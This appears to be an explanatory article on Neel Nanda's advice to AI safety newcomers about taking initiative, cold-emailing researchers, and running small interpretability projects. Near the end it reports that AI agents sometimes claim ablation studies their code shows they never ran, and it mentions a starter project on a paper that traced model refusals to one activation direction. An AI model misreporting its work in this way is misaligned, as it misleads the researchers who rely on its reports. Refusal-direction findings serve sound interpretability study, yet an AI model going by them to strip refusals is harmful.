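# Neel Nanda's advice to AI safety newcomers: take initiative and contact researchers unasked

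## What does Neel Nanda advise, and why?

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies the inside of trained neural networks to explain what they do. Since 2020 he has given advice, first on a personal blog and later in guides and interviews. Some of it now reaches people who want to enter AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. He tells these newcomers to send cold emails to researchers they have never met, start projects without waiting for permission, and accept opportunities with little downside. He thinks most people take initiative less often than would be good for them, and that it is a skill they can train.

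According to Nanda's *About Me*, he studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, graduated in 2020, and interned at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump Trading before deciding against a career in finance. He spent the year after graduating on three AI safety internships, at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI. He then worked at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, did independent research, and moved to Google DeepMind. *Neel Nanda*, his mentor page at MATS, a paid research programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, gives his title as Senior Research Scientist and the number of his group's alumni as about 50. He was still at Google DeepMind on 20 October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) covered his public disagreement with another researcher over how readable neural networks are. *A Pragmatic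 Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes his team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks and towards problems that bear directly on safety.

### Why people act too little

Nanda first made the argument in *Become a person who Actually Does Things*, from June 2020. The post was the third in a series he wrote daily to cure himself of perfectionism, and he warns blog readers that these posts are rough first drafts with much of the nuance cut. He writes that reaching a goal requires both working out what to do and doing it. He had tended to treat the first as the bottleneck, as if action would follow automatically from a clever enough plan. But a good plan achieves no more than a bad one if nobody acts on it.

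Nanda would know for months that he exercised too little or disliked his courses without asking himself what to do about it. When he did ask, he always found a reason to wait. He could do it tomorrow, it was not a priority, or it would never work. Each of these reasons is sometimes true, which makes them hard to rebut one at a time, so he stopped trying. Instead, he asks which choice would make him more like the person he wants to become, and he practises on small things, such as refilling the empty water jug on the table. It hardly matters whether a given small action was the right one, because the habit is supposed to help him take a big opportunity on the rare occasion that one arrives.

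The argument depends mostly on that last step, and Nanda's only evidence for it in the post is his own experience. Somebody could become very reliable about water jugs and still freeze when facing a career decision.

The second post, Nanda's *Taking Social Initiative*, followed at the start of July 2020 and applied the same idea to dealing with other people, such as making friends, organising events and asking strangers for advice. This is social agency, the part of getting things done that involves asking others for time, help or introductions. He suggests that people hold back because they can easily picture seeming pushy or being laughed at, whereas nobody sees, or gets blamed for, the friendship or job that never comes about because they stayed silent. He therefore treats fear of asking as a cognitive bias that makes people ask too little and should be corrected like any other.

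His crude correction is to take the initiative whenever he is on the borderline about it. Simple algebra, which he does not use himself, shows why this could work. Suppose a request is worth *v* to the person making it, but fear lowers every estimate by *b*, so the person perceives only *v* − *b*. A request that seems evenly balanced has *v* − *b* = 0, so it is actually worth *b*. Acting in all such cases gains *b* each time on average, even if the person judges none of them more accurately. But if a person overrates their own requests, *b* is negative and the rule does harm.

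Nanda has a further reason to expect too little initiative, this time from economics. Whoever organises the study group or the party bears all the effort, while everyone who comes shares the benefit, so people will supply less of it than they would jointly like. He also argues that a request is an opportunity which the other person is free to turn down. Among his suggestions is to cold email people whose work one admires, and he says that specific comments on an academic's paper can go down very well. (His detailed rules for such messages came later, in 2025.)

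Nanda's evidence comes from his observations of himself and his circle. He estimates that at least 80% of his friendships would be worse or would not exist without his habit of taking initiative. He has also often seen people rewarded for stepping outside their comfort zone, and rarely seen it go badly. These observations would not include a recipient who found a message tiresome and never answered. Nanda also acknowledges that much of his networking was among effective altruists, whose movement seeks the most effective ways to do good. He calls them "unusually nice people" and says their reactions may not be typical.

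### What he means by agency

By October 2021, Nanda was calling all this "agency", which *What's Stopping You?* defines as "doing what is needed to achieve your goals". He admits that this sounds trivial, since nobody sets out to fail at their goals, but he makes it more specific by describing the skills involved. An agentic person notices defaults, meaning the paths and norms people follow without choosing them, and checks whether they serve the goal. An agentic person also looks for opportunities or makes them, keeps in mind what each action is for, follows through on intentions, aims high, and does not assume that somebody else will deal with a problem.

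Nanda distinguishes agency from effort. A student who keeps rereading the same notes works harder but shows less agency than one who learns the material in half the time through spaced repetition (reviewing it at lengthening intervals), or who realises the course is of no use to them and drops it. Agency does not require rebellion either. A student who needs good grades for a job and studies hard for exams is being agentic, even if that looks conventional. Agency is also relative to the person, so a socially anxious introvert who throws one party shows more of it than an extrovert who throws one every week.

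He then asks what holds people back, and separates defaults, such as the belief that a maths student goes into software, finance or academia, from constraints, such as a shortage of money, energy, time, health or attention. Noticing a default can greatly weaken it, although he found that going against one still took willpower. To make it easier, he practised being weird in useful ways and sought out ambitious friends. Noticing a constraint, such as exhaustion, doesn't remove it. When he was short of time and headspace, he kept Sunday afternoons free, dropped his lowest-priority commitments, and made himself fill in a form estimating the hours a new commitment would take before he accepted it.

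The post's main practical advice is to notice an idea when it appears, examine it before flinching away, act on it, and then take some satisfaction in having acted, so that the next time is easier. Nanda does not walk through a full example, but the decision he calls by far his most significant fits these steps well.

Nanda had long intended to stay at Cambridge for a fourth year and a master's degree, then do a PhD in maths or work in finance. Most of his friends were staying. The alternative was to leave and try AI safety research. Fear of risk, the first filter on his list, would have applied here, since leaving "felt risky and scary". The post has two remedies. The first is to suppose the plan goes wrong, spell out concretely how bad that would be, and work out what one could do about it. For a student in his position, failure might mean a year's delay and an awkward explanation to a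 PhD admissions committee, which is unpleasant but survivable. The second is to redefine failure. He says he spent the year trying to find out whether alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) might be a path for him, and a year with that aim succeeds even if the answer is no.

Nanda did three internships back to back. He reported afterwards that he was less averse to risk, a better engineer and researcher, and clearer about why alignment matters, and that he had a job he was excited about. One weakness of learning from such stories is that he already knew this one had turned out well when he wrote it up. How much of his later career he owes to luck is a separate question.

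Nanda advises people who are not facing a decision of that size to practise where feedback comes fast. He suggests setting a five-minute timer and doing as much as possible before it rings, telling a friend what they intend to do so that it is harder to drop, and holding a weekly review to ask which opportunities came up and what a more ambitious person would have done with them. He would rather people learned to act before they learned to choose well, because people who try to learn both at once tend to do nothing.

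### Drawbacks and objections

Nanda states several limits to this advice. *Taking Social Initiative* opens with a warning that some people already take far too much initiative and need the opposite advice, though Nanda guesses that most of his readers are in no danger of becoming like them by accident. *What's Stopping You?* has a section on the drawbacks of agency. Agency is tiring, and a default path can be pleasant and perfectly good. Agency also has social costs where people punish oddness. Non-conformity can also become a habit, leading people to ignore standard practices that exist for a reason.

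The drawback that matters most for careers is variance. Nanda writes that the usual path is fairly safe and that leaving it opens up both better and much worse outcomes. His example of the worse kind is someone who experiments with drugs without knowing how to do it safely. This explains why the third part of his advice is limited to opportunities with a small downside. If the worst that can come of sending an email is no reply, extra variance can only help the sender. But "act in borderline cases" is a poor rule for decisions with a large downside, such as quitting a job or a degree without savings.

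Readers raised other objections when Nanda reposted the first essay on the web forum LessWrong. One imagined a person who follows its advice by trying to fix everything wrong in their life, runs out of time, decides that only some problems are worth tackling, starts dismissing most of them, and ends up saying "I can do this tomorrow" as before. Nanda replied that people take too few opportunities, so taking somewhat more would be an improvement, but nobody needs to take all of them. He accepted that the advice could go wrong, for instance for a student who signs up for too many activities and burns out, and said he did not know how to help people out of paralysis and teach them to be selective at the same time. Another critic objected that the essay did not mention moderation, and Nanda conceded that he lives in a bubble.

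The objection is partly right, because Nanda's claim is about the average reader. Each reader still has to judge for themselves whether they take too little initiative or too much, and he says people are bad at judging this.

Someone else on the same forum was collecting resources on how to become far more agentic, in order to contribute to AI safety. This person liked the first essay's emphasis on identity but found the advice too broad to act on, and wanted something closer to a training programme, with exercises and a way to measure progress. The same person suggested that if agency turned out to be rare and untrainable, the field should build more courses, degrees and fellowships so that people could contribute without it. Nanda answered that the problem was hard in general and pointed to *What's Stopping You?*, a more specific post that includes exercises and the sequence described above.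 In a later review, though, he rated that post only "OK, but not great" at building agency in readers. He thought a workshop would do much better, and had vague plans to run one but never got round to it.

Another commenter in that discussion doubted that more agency was what AI safety needed, since people could already follow established routes by studying AI and doing research, earning money and donating it, or working to persuade the public. This objection is more about the field than about Nanda's view of psychology. Even if he is right that people ask and act too little, a newcomer's main obstacle might be a lack of research skill or a shortage of paid positions rather than passivity.

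### From self-improvement to AI safety

None of the three posts is addressed to AI safety newcomers, though the last mentions his own move into the field. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Neel Nanda on Effective Planning and Building Habits that Stick*, he likewise treated productivity as one case of pursuing goals in general.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, used the first post for a narrower purpose. According to its *Template Session Plan*, the March 2024 run of its alignment course had an icebreaker and seven weekly learning sessions, after which participants spent four weeks on a project of their own. BlueDot published an audio version of Nanda's *Become a Person who Actually Does Things* (2024) on 17 April. In an accompanying note, it described the four project weeks as a chance to build something that would move the listener closer to contributing. It also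 warned listeners against thinking that they can't do something, or that somebody else is probably doing it already: "You probably can do X, and it's unlikely anyone is doing Y!" BlueDot added the claim that anyone else is unlikely to be doing it. Nanda urges readers to do what nobody is doing, but his post doesn't include an estimate of how much in AI safety is going undone. BlueDot also applied the point to asking for help, telling participants in its *alignment project guidance* that the bar for doing so "should be very low".

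The course's results give a rough idea of how much encouragement achieves. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that 74% of participants attended the last learning session, 54% the first project session and 39% the last one. 36% submitted a project, up from 17% in the previous run, in March 2023. No evidence links the rise to Nanda's essay. Jones thinks that publishing project details early, and having participants come up with ideas before the project weeks began, helped attendance. BlueDot assigned only one short reading a week during the project phase, partly because "it's very hard to give good general advice". Participants found those readings less helpful and less targeted than the earlier ones.

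In the project sessions, they most valued having to account for their progress. Each of the first three sessions ended with everyone writing down what they would finish before the next meeting. Nanda similarly advises readers to tell a friend what they intend to do, which provides some of the structure that the reader on LessWrong had found missing.

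## How should a newcomer write to a researcher they do not know?

By 2025, Nanda was getting more requests than he could answer, and his detailed advice on cold emails starts from the reader's position. *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG* (Nanda and Jemima, 2025) is for people going to Effective Altruism Global (EAG), a conference series where attendees routinely message strangers to book meetings. Nanda gave similar advice that September in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

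### What the recipient has to decide

When Nanda gets a cold message, he tries to estimate how much good he would do by helping the sender. He likes helping and doesn't need anything in return, so the sender has no reason to offer him a benefit. He needs enough information to make the estimate, and everything else in the message slows him down.

Nanda says there is a "decent chance" he will answer an email if he can do so within a minute, but he has a high bar for anything that takes longer. He either replies immediately or never looks at the email again. He therefore tells senders to assume that the reader is busy and could stop at any line.

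Most of his rules follow from this. The strongest facts should come first, because the reader may never get to the later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader has a 20% chance of giving up after each sentence. The chance of reaching the fourth sentence is then 0.8³, or about 51%, so a sender who opens with three sentences of pleasantries would lose about half of such readers before telling them anything. The chance of reaching the tenth sentence is 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

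Short messages, bullet points and bold key phrases help for the same reason. When a request needs more background than fits in a short email, Nanda likes a one-paragraph summary with a link to a longer document, which he can open if interested. He says he would not read the same material as a 3,000-word email. Because he answers immediately or not at all, the message should include a prominent, specific question that he could answer on the spot.

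### The five parts of a message

Nanda and Jemima recommend starting with one or two sentences of background, such as the sender's job or studies and any research experience. How much detail to give depends on the reader. For example, an interpretability researcher will learn much more from the name of a former supervisor who works in interpretability than from the name of one who is a molecular biologist.

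Nanda advises that the sender then give one to three pieces of evidence that they are likely to do valuable work. This can be a credential, such as a prize the reader may have heard of, a prestigious employer or a paper, or a recommendation from someone the reader trusts. But Nanda wants anything that would change his estimate, and he told 80,000 Hours that a real contribution to a useful open-source library often interests him more than membership of a particular lab. For someone early in their career, steady self-teaching is evidence of conscientiousness. He expects less from people at that stage and looks more at how fast they are improving.

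Many people find it embarrassing to list their achievements. Nanda would rather they boasted, though he admits that such lists are a noisy guide to ability. He suggests presenting the list as a way to save the reader time, by acknowledging that they must get many such emails and continuing, "So to help you prioritise, here's some key info about me". Nanda and Jemima realise that this advice may make some people feel like impostors. They tell those people to write anyway, to start early, and to contact a mix of more and less busy people. Messages to less busy people can be much less polished.

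The third part explains what help the sender wants, in a sentence to a paragraph. Nanda is most keen to help when he can see how his advice would change something, such as a choice between two job offers or the direction of a new project. He also thinks general advice is worth giving to promising people who will face many such choices later.

In the fourth part, the sender explains why this particular person can help, though they can leave this out if the reason is obvious. If the recipient has already written about the subject, the sender should say they have read that work and explain what it did not answer. Otherwise the researcher may spend the conversation repeating a blog post less clearly than they wrote it.

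The message should end with at least one concrete question. A good question can be answered quickly and shows that the sender has already thought about the problem. Nanda says he is willing to teach someone who proposes a good extension to a paper, if he has time.

This order puts the question last, where a reader who gives up early will not see it, but Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a quick question should be extremely prominent. Bold type partly solves this, and so would putting the question in the subject line. Someone who only wants a one-minute answer could reasonably put the question first and cut most of the rest.

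### Whom to write to, and what to ask for

Nanda encourages anyone thinking of emailing him to email somebody else. Newcomers tend to write to whoever comes to mind first, usually the head of a team or a well-known professor, but these people get the most messages and have the least time. For a technical question or general advice, a more junior researcher is often just as useful. Nanda says the same about mentorship, which takes far more time, and gives the example of someone who joined his team within the last six months.

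Nanda's rule of thumb is to write to a paper's first author rather than its last. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, while the last is often the senior person who supervised it, so the first author may know more about why a particular experiment failed.

He also advises against asking a stranger to be a mentor. Mentoring someone on a project takes weeks or months, and the recipient would have to commit to it knowing almost nothing about the sender. Discussing the recipient's paper or giving feedback on a few project ideas takes much less time. It also helps both people find out whether they work well together, and can lead to a longer arrangement. Nanda sends people who ask him for mentorship to the MATS application form.

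### A worked example

This example is invented, including the paper and the results. Marta analyses data for a hospital and wants to move into interpretability. She addresses the first draft of her message to the head of a large research team. She addresses the second to a researcher who joined that team in the spring and was first author on a paper she has studied. The paper describes a detector that uses a language model's internal activity to tell when the model is stating something false.

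| Part | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Background | I hope you are well. My name is Marta and AI has fascinated me for many years. | I'm a hospital data analyst in Gdańsk, and I'm moving into interpretability research. |
| Evidence | I am hard-working, I learn quickly, and I have read a great deal about AI safety. | Last month I re-ran the main experiment from your false-statements paper on a smaller model. **The detector was right 90% of the time in English but only 65% in Polish** (two-page write-up linked). |
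| Help wanted | I am looking for a mentor who can guide me into the field. | I have two free weeks in March to find out why, and I'd like to start with the likelier explanation. |
| Why this person | I greatly admire your work. | You wrote that you expected the method to carry over to other languages, so you may already have a guess. |
| Question | Would you be willing to supervise me? | **Would you retrain the detector on Polish examples first, or check whether the small model knows the answers in Polish at all?** |

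Marta could send the first draft to any researcher in the field without changing a word. The recipient can't check from it that she works hard or learns quickly, and any answer other than no would take at least a minute. In the second draft, she asks the recipient to choose between two options, which they can do in one line. Someone who reads only the bold type will still see what she found and what she wants to know.

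The second draft improves most in its evidence, which Marta could not have strengthened by rewording alone. Re-running the experiment is what Nanda calls proof of work, something that took effort and is hard to fake. It also shows her interest in this particular researcher, and Nanda says people find it very flattering when someone builds on their research. Without the experiment, an honest second draft would have been shorter and clearer than the first but not much more persuasive.

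### How often do strangers answer?

Nanda's rules describe what works on him, and presumably on people who get similar email. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, said he could endorse almost all of them. Neither gave figures for how many messages he answers. Several experiments in other fields have found widely varying response rates.

Milkman, Akinola and Chugh (2015), in *What Happens Before*, ran the experiment closest to a newcomer's situation. In spring 2010 they emailed 6,548 professors at 259 American universities, posing as students thinking of applying for a doctorate. They asked each professor for ten minutes, either that day or the following Monday, to discuss the professor's work and any chance to get involved in it. The emails differed only in the day and the student's name, which signalled a sex and one of five ethnic groups.

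Within a week, 67% of the professors had replied, and nearly all of them were willing to help in some way. They sent 95% of the replies within 48 hours, which suggests that other researchers, like Nanda, tend to answer quickly or not at all. The email was poor by his standards, since it contained no evidence of ability, no sign that the student had read the professor's work and no specific question. But professors need doctoral students, and talking to applicants is a normal part of their job. The sample also covered ordinary faculty in doctoral programmes rather than the most famous people in each field.

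Response rates were much lower when recipients had no such reason to reply. In *Informed Choices*, Gallen and Wasserman (2026) had real American undergraduates send prepared messages on a professional networking site to people working in finance, consulting, law and data science. The main analysis covers 76 students and 7,367 recipients, 12% of whom replied. A broad question about the pros and cons of the recipient's career got a 10% response rate, while specific questions about work-life balance and competitive culture got 14% and 15%.

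Because Gallen and Wasserman assigned the messages at random, this is fairly good evidence for Nanda's advice to ask something concrete. But the specific questions were also designed to invite a yes or no, so the gain may have occurred because they were easier to answer. Either explanation fits his account of a reader who has only a minute. No comparable test supports his advice on bold type or on listing achievements.

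The third experiment involved a larger request. For *Gender Discrimination against Pre-PhD Students* (2023), Berger, Doerrenberg and colleagues emailed 2,356 members of the association of German-speaking economists on behalf of two real master's students, asking the economists to rate up to 100 journals from neighbouring disciplines. Of those emailed, 11% opened the survey.

None of these experiments involved AI safety researchers. The response rate for a well-aimed message to a junior researcher might be anywhere from 12%, the rate for networking messages, to 67%, the rate for prospective doctoral students. AI safety has strong norms of helping newcomers, at least around EAG, but its best-known researchers get more requests than they have time for. People wrote the messages in all three experiments, and researchers may now be warier because language models can produce a plausible email in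 seconds.

Even the lower figure is a reason to write to several people. If each recipient independently has a 12% chance of answering, ten messages give a 72% chance of at least one reply (1 − 0.88¹⁰). A newcomer can therefore infer very little about themselves from one unanswered email. They can infer more if ten go unanswered, particularly if all ten had the same weakness, because the chances of a reply are then no longer independent.

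### Differences by sex and ethnicity

The same message gets more replies for some senders than for others. In an experiment by Milkman and colleagues, professors in nearly every broad discipline answered white men more often than women and ethnic minorities taken together. Scientific American's *Sex and Race Discrimination in Academia Starts Even Before Grad School* reports that the gap was widest in business, where 87% of white men got a reply, compared with 62% of women and ethnic minorities.

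In engineering and computer science, the closest of these disciplines to AI safety, the gap between white men and everyone else was about 11 percentage points when students asked to meet the following week. The gap was 17 points for men with Chinese names, 18 for men with Indian names, and about 5 for white women, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Across all disciplines, the bias appeared only when students asked to meet the following week, not the same day. Departments with more women and minorities on the faculty were no fairer.

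The other two experiments had mixed results for women. Gallen and Wasserman found that male and female students were equally likely to get a reply to the broad question, but replies to women were twice as likely to mention work-life balance. In a separate survey at the same university, women wanted less information about this than men did. Berger and colleagues found that male economists responded 46% more often to the female student than to the male one, while female economists responded 178% more often to the male student. The experiment used only one sender of each sex, so the particular names could explain part of that difference. In a follow-up survey, people rated the man's name slightly less favourably than other common male names.

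The results from engineering and computer science are discouraging for a newcomer with a Chinese or Indian name, and they make the lack of a reply even weaker evidence about the quality of the message. Strong evidence of ability might narrow the gap by giving the reader something other than a name to judge by. The experiment didn't test this, because its fictional students had no achievements to mention.

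### Do people underestimate their chances?

Nanda's case for asking more often assumes that people are too pessimistic about the response. *If you need help, just ask* (Flynn and Lake, 2008) supports this for face-to-face requests. It found that people underestimated the likelihood of a stranger agreeing to help by as much as 50%.

In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley report six further experiments with 2,118 people in the United States. People who needed help underestimated how willing others were to give it and how good the helpers would feel afterwards, and they overestimated the inconvenience. In one experiment, visitors to a park imagined either borrowing a stranger's phone or being asked to lend theirs. On a scale from 0 to 10, the borrowers rated the stranger's willingness to help at 5.2, while the lenders rated their own at 6.7. Both groups guessed that about half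 of people would agree, however, so this experiment did not reproduce one of the earlier results.

These findings, often used to encourage people to ask, may not apply to email. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had 45 students each predict how many of ten strangers would agree to fill in a questionnaire, then ask them either in person or by email. On average, students who asked in person expected about 5 to agree and got 7, while those who emailed expected 5.5 and got 0.2, or about 2%.

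In a second experiment, the students asked people who had agreed to fill in a paid questionnaire to also proofread a document without pay. The students again expected too few people to agree in person and too many by email. People trusted them less when asked by email, which the students had not foreseen. They knew they were trustworthy and did not imagine how their message would look to a stranger.

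This result suggests that people can be too optimistic about requests sent by email, even if fear of asking makes them too pessimistic in person. That weakens Nanda's argument from bias, at least for cold messages, but his advice can still be sound without it. Suppose a message takes half an hour to write and a useful answer would save ten hours of misdirected work. Sending it is then worthwhile if the chance of such an answer is above 5%. The networking messages would meet that threshold if about half of the replies were useful, but the emailed questionnaire would not. A link to work based on the recipient's own paper also gives them some reason to trust the sender, which a questionnaire does not, but these experiments did not test whether that is enough.

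According to Toronto Metropolitan University, Roghanizad and Bohns found in a 2022 follow-up that people expected the choice of channel to make little or no difference, but asking face to face worked far better than any alternative. People also underestimated how much better richer channels, such as a call, worked than email. These findings suggest using email to get a conversation. At EAG, a cold message is usually meant to arrange a meeting in person. Elsewhere, Nanda considers an introduction from a mutual acquaintance better than a cold email, so a newcomer who can get one should try that first.

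## Which projects should a newcomer start without permission?

The strongest part of Marta's invented email was an experiment she had run on her own. Much of Nanda's guide to entering mechanistic interpretability, which he updated in September 2025, explains how someone without a supervisor can reach the point of running such experiments. He recommends starting with projects small enough to throw away. He thinks the field is unusually easy to learn on your own because there is plenty of teaching material, experiments need little computing power, and results come quickly.

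### Basics, mini-projects, sprints

Nanda advises newcomers who know some Python to spend at most one full-time month, about 200 hours, on the basics, then move on even if they don't feel ready. In that time, they learn linear algebra, write a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch, and practise the field's main techniques through coding exercises.

Newcomers spend the next two to four weeks on mini-projects, throwaway pieces of research that take one to five days each. They then work in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint, they spend an hour or two reviewing it, then switch to something else unless the project is going really well. The sprints they continue become longer projects.

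Nanda orders the stages this way because people learn a skill faster when they quickly find out how they did. He sorts research skills roughly as follows:

| Feedback arrives within | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a project; spotting a bad idea before working on it |
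| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

A newcomer who does five three-day projects in fifteen working days gets stuck, recovers and reviews their mistakes five times, rather than perhaps only once on a single three-week project. Beginners can't yet generate good ideas, so Nanda tells them to "cheat" by extending a published paper or borrowing an idea from a mentor.

Nanda says academics often make the mistake of reading papers for months before writing any code. He thinks reading is more useful once people have learned from a project what they don't know. He would skim most papers and study a few closely. The argument is weaker outside interpretability, for instance in AI policy, where a newcomer can rarely test an idea in an afternoon.

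A recent graduate commenting on the guide asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area before learning the basics. The graduate admitted to following links until some article recommended a different path, and getting much less done as a result. Nanda replied that trying the basics is one of the best ways to choose. Many applicants to his MATS stream who are new to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project, and he expects them to learn more from it about whether they want to do the work than they would from a lot of reading. He added that trying things out helps less for people who care more about how a line of research would make AI safer than about personal fit.

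### A starter project, step by step

One of Nanda's exercises is to make GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, write more cheerfully by changing its internal activity. After each of its 12 layers, the model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 768 numbers, called activations.

1. The newcomer has a larger language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
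2. They run all 64 through GPT-2 Small and record the activations at a middle layer. They leave out each prompt's first token, which often has abnormally large activations, and average the rest to get one list of 768 numbers per prompt.
3. They average the 32 happy lists, average the 32 sad lists, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a steering vector, *v*.
4. While GPT-2 Small continues some new prompts, they add *c* × *v* to its activations at the same layer, where *c* sets the strength.
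5. They have another language model rate how happy each continuation seems, and compare the scores with and without steering.

Subtracting the sad average from the happy average removes whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as being short English sentences, and keeps what differs. For example, if the happy average were (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the sad average (0.8, 0.5, −0.2), the difference would be (1.2, 0, −0.8). The middle number cancels because it is the same in both averages. The results depend heavily on *c*, so the newcomer should try several values.

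A higher happiness score doesn't show that *v* represents happiness. Nanda suggests setting a timer for five minutes and listing ways a hypothesis could be false. The happy prompts might all mention parties, so that *v* mostly makes the model write about parties. Or any large disturbance might raise the score. The newcomer can check this by adding a random vector of the same length. Nanda cites a published method for making models unlearn information, whose inventors believed they had found a meaningful vector. Later researchers found that a random one worked just as well.

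The newcomer should also check whether steering works better than writing a more cheerful prompt, and show randomly chosen outputs instead of the best ones. These checks make the exercise a reasonable mini-project. A natural next step is one of Nanda's suggested starter projects, based on a paper that traced models' refusals of harmful requests to a single direction in their activations. Repeating this on a new model is fairly easy because the data already exist, but applying the method to a different behaviour is harder. He also suggests testing whether a detector of true and false statements still works on newer models. He advises beginners to avoid highly technical papers and anything that needs a lot of computing power.

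Nanda says exploring without a plan is fine as long as the newcomer keeps learning. After two hours of learning nothing, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can pick another problem.

Nanda's list of topics will go out of date. He warns that interpretability has fads, and he no longer recommends the kind of toy-model work he once did. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. The topic hardly matters for a throwaway project, but anyone hoping to impress a particular team should check what it works on now.

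### Confidence before judgement

Nanda acknowledges that unsupervised research has a serious weakness, because beginners often feel sure of their ideas well before they can recognise a bad one. Experienced researchers often feel sure because they have what he calls research taste, meaning intuitions about which ideas and experiments will work out. He thinks it can be good for beginners to follow a conviction once or twice and find out that they were wrong, particularly while their projects last only a few days. When another commenter asked how a beginner can tell whether a question is worth investigating, he recommended "just not caring" at first.

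This works only if the beginner discovers the mistake. A five-day limit caps the time they lose, but someone who never thinks of the random-vector test will still believe the result. Nanda tells people to assume every result is false until they have tried hard to disprove it, and to be most suspicious of exciting ones. He also suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the work when asking a language model to criticise it, so that the model doesn't flatter them. But he says this "probably won't work" for finding holes in a research argument.

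Even experienced researchers who work with colleagues can reach false conclusions. Nanda is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. *The Field at a Glance* (induction1, 2026), by a newcomer who draws heavily on Nanda's writing, warns of incorrect conclusions and traps that can waste hundreds of hours. Beginners therefore need someone to check their work early. That person doesn't have to be a mentor. Nanda says collaborators are much easier to find than mentors, for example through online interpretability groups, local AI safety hubs and universities.

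### Why publish the results?

Mini-projects can stay private. Once people reach the sprints, Nanda wants them to publish the ones that go well as blog posts or papers, partly because research that nobody reads achieves nothing. He also thinks public work is the best credential a newcomer can have. Hiring managers know little about applicants, who all want to look like a perfect fit, so they rely on evidence that is hard to fake.

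Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a paper is a "portable credential", because people care about good work whether the author did it in a prestigious PhD programme or alone. But they need enough time to realise it is good. Busy people use shortcuts, and he accepts that they are more likely to give that time to someone from a prestigious lab. To reduce this disadvantage, he suggests that unknown authors tell researchers in related areas about their work or meet them at conferences.

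Publishing a paper, unlike a blog post, can also take a little permission. A first-time author on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, needs an endorsement from someone who already has several papers there.

Nanda would rather see a carefully analysed negative result than a weakly supported positive one. Experienced researchers can usually recognise hype, he says, and they may be deciding whether to hire the author. But good research may not be enough to get a job at a large company. His team often turns down otherwise promising researchers because they lack engineering skills, such as the ability to work in a large codebase shared by hundreds of people. Small solo projects don't teach or demonstrate this, and he has little advice on how to learn it elsewhere.

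### Does a finished project still prove ability?

Nanda's guide already recommended using language models for most research code. He partly credited them for how much his MATS mentees had improved in six months, and he expected his advice on learning with them to be out of date soon. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent could probably complete the steering exercise and write it up with very little help.

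AI agents make a finished project weaker evidence that an applicant is a strong researcher. Suppose 20% of applicants are strong, and that without AI 80% of them could produce a decent project, compared with 20% of the others. An applicant who has one is then 50% likely to be strong. If agents raise those figures to 95% and 80%, the chance drops to 23%, barely above the 20% for all applicants. These numbers are invented, but in general a project is informative only to the extent that weaker applicants find it harder to produce.

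AI agents may also reduce the demand for beginners' help. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to test new ideas by putting something together himself or asking a student to run a short experiment, close to what Nanda calls a mini-project. Papailiopoulos can now get a first answer from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a few days of computing time. Newcomers may learn faster because the same tools let them try more ideas in a week, even as each project impresses people less.

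Checking results is still difficult. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes AI models that already do interpretability research when instructed. In 2025 the bottleneck moved from running experiments to reviewing the results and deciding whether to trust them. Agents sometimes report ablation studies, which remove one part of a system to see whether it matters, when their code shows they didn't run them. A newcomer who finds and corrects such an error shows a skill that agents don't yet reliably have. Nanda advises rewriting key experiments by hand if an AI wrote most of the code, which helps a newcomer catch mistakes and understand the work well enough to defend it.

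In 2025, Nanda let applicants to his MATS stream use any tools they liked, including AI, because he wanted to see how well they would do research with the tools they would actually use. But he said he would reject write-ups that read like careless machine output. A public project can still lead to a conversation in which a researcher can ask the newcomer why they chose the question and which checks nearly overturned the result. Some selectors now test these abilities directly. In 2026, MATS gave applicants to its empirical track standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill.

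### Saying yes, and leaving a PhD early

Nanda's rule is to say yes to opportunities even if they seem scary, as long as the downside is fairly low. His example is becoming lead of his team at DeepMind, which he says happened "by accident". He joined expecting to be an individual researcher, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and he took over without knowing whether he would be good at it. At worst, he says, he would have done the job badly and stepped down, and the company would have chosen someone else.

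That worst case is mild for Nanda, but the people he managed would have suffered part of the harm, so his rule needs to count the downside for everyone affected. The same concern comes up in criticism of the slogan "you can just do things", which Nanda chose as the main lesson he wanted listeners to remember. Hall, in *Can You Just Do Things?*, had mixed feelings about using it as the title of her own book on agency, because she hears people say it after they do something antisocial. She still thinks most people take too few risks. The mini-projects in Nanda's guide largely avoid this problem, since a failed steering experiment harms nobody else.

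Nanda applies similar reasoning to PhDs. He doesn't have one, and he joked that the most important factor in his success was not wasting five years on a PhD. He sees a PhD as a place to learn, so a student who gets a better offer, such as a research job at a serious organisation, has no particular reason to finish. He suggests that students look at their alternatives at least every six months. They can often take a year's leave and return if the new job goes badly, so the risk is small.

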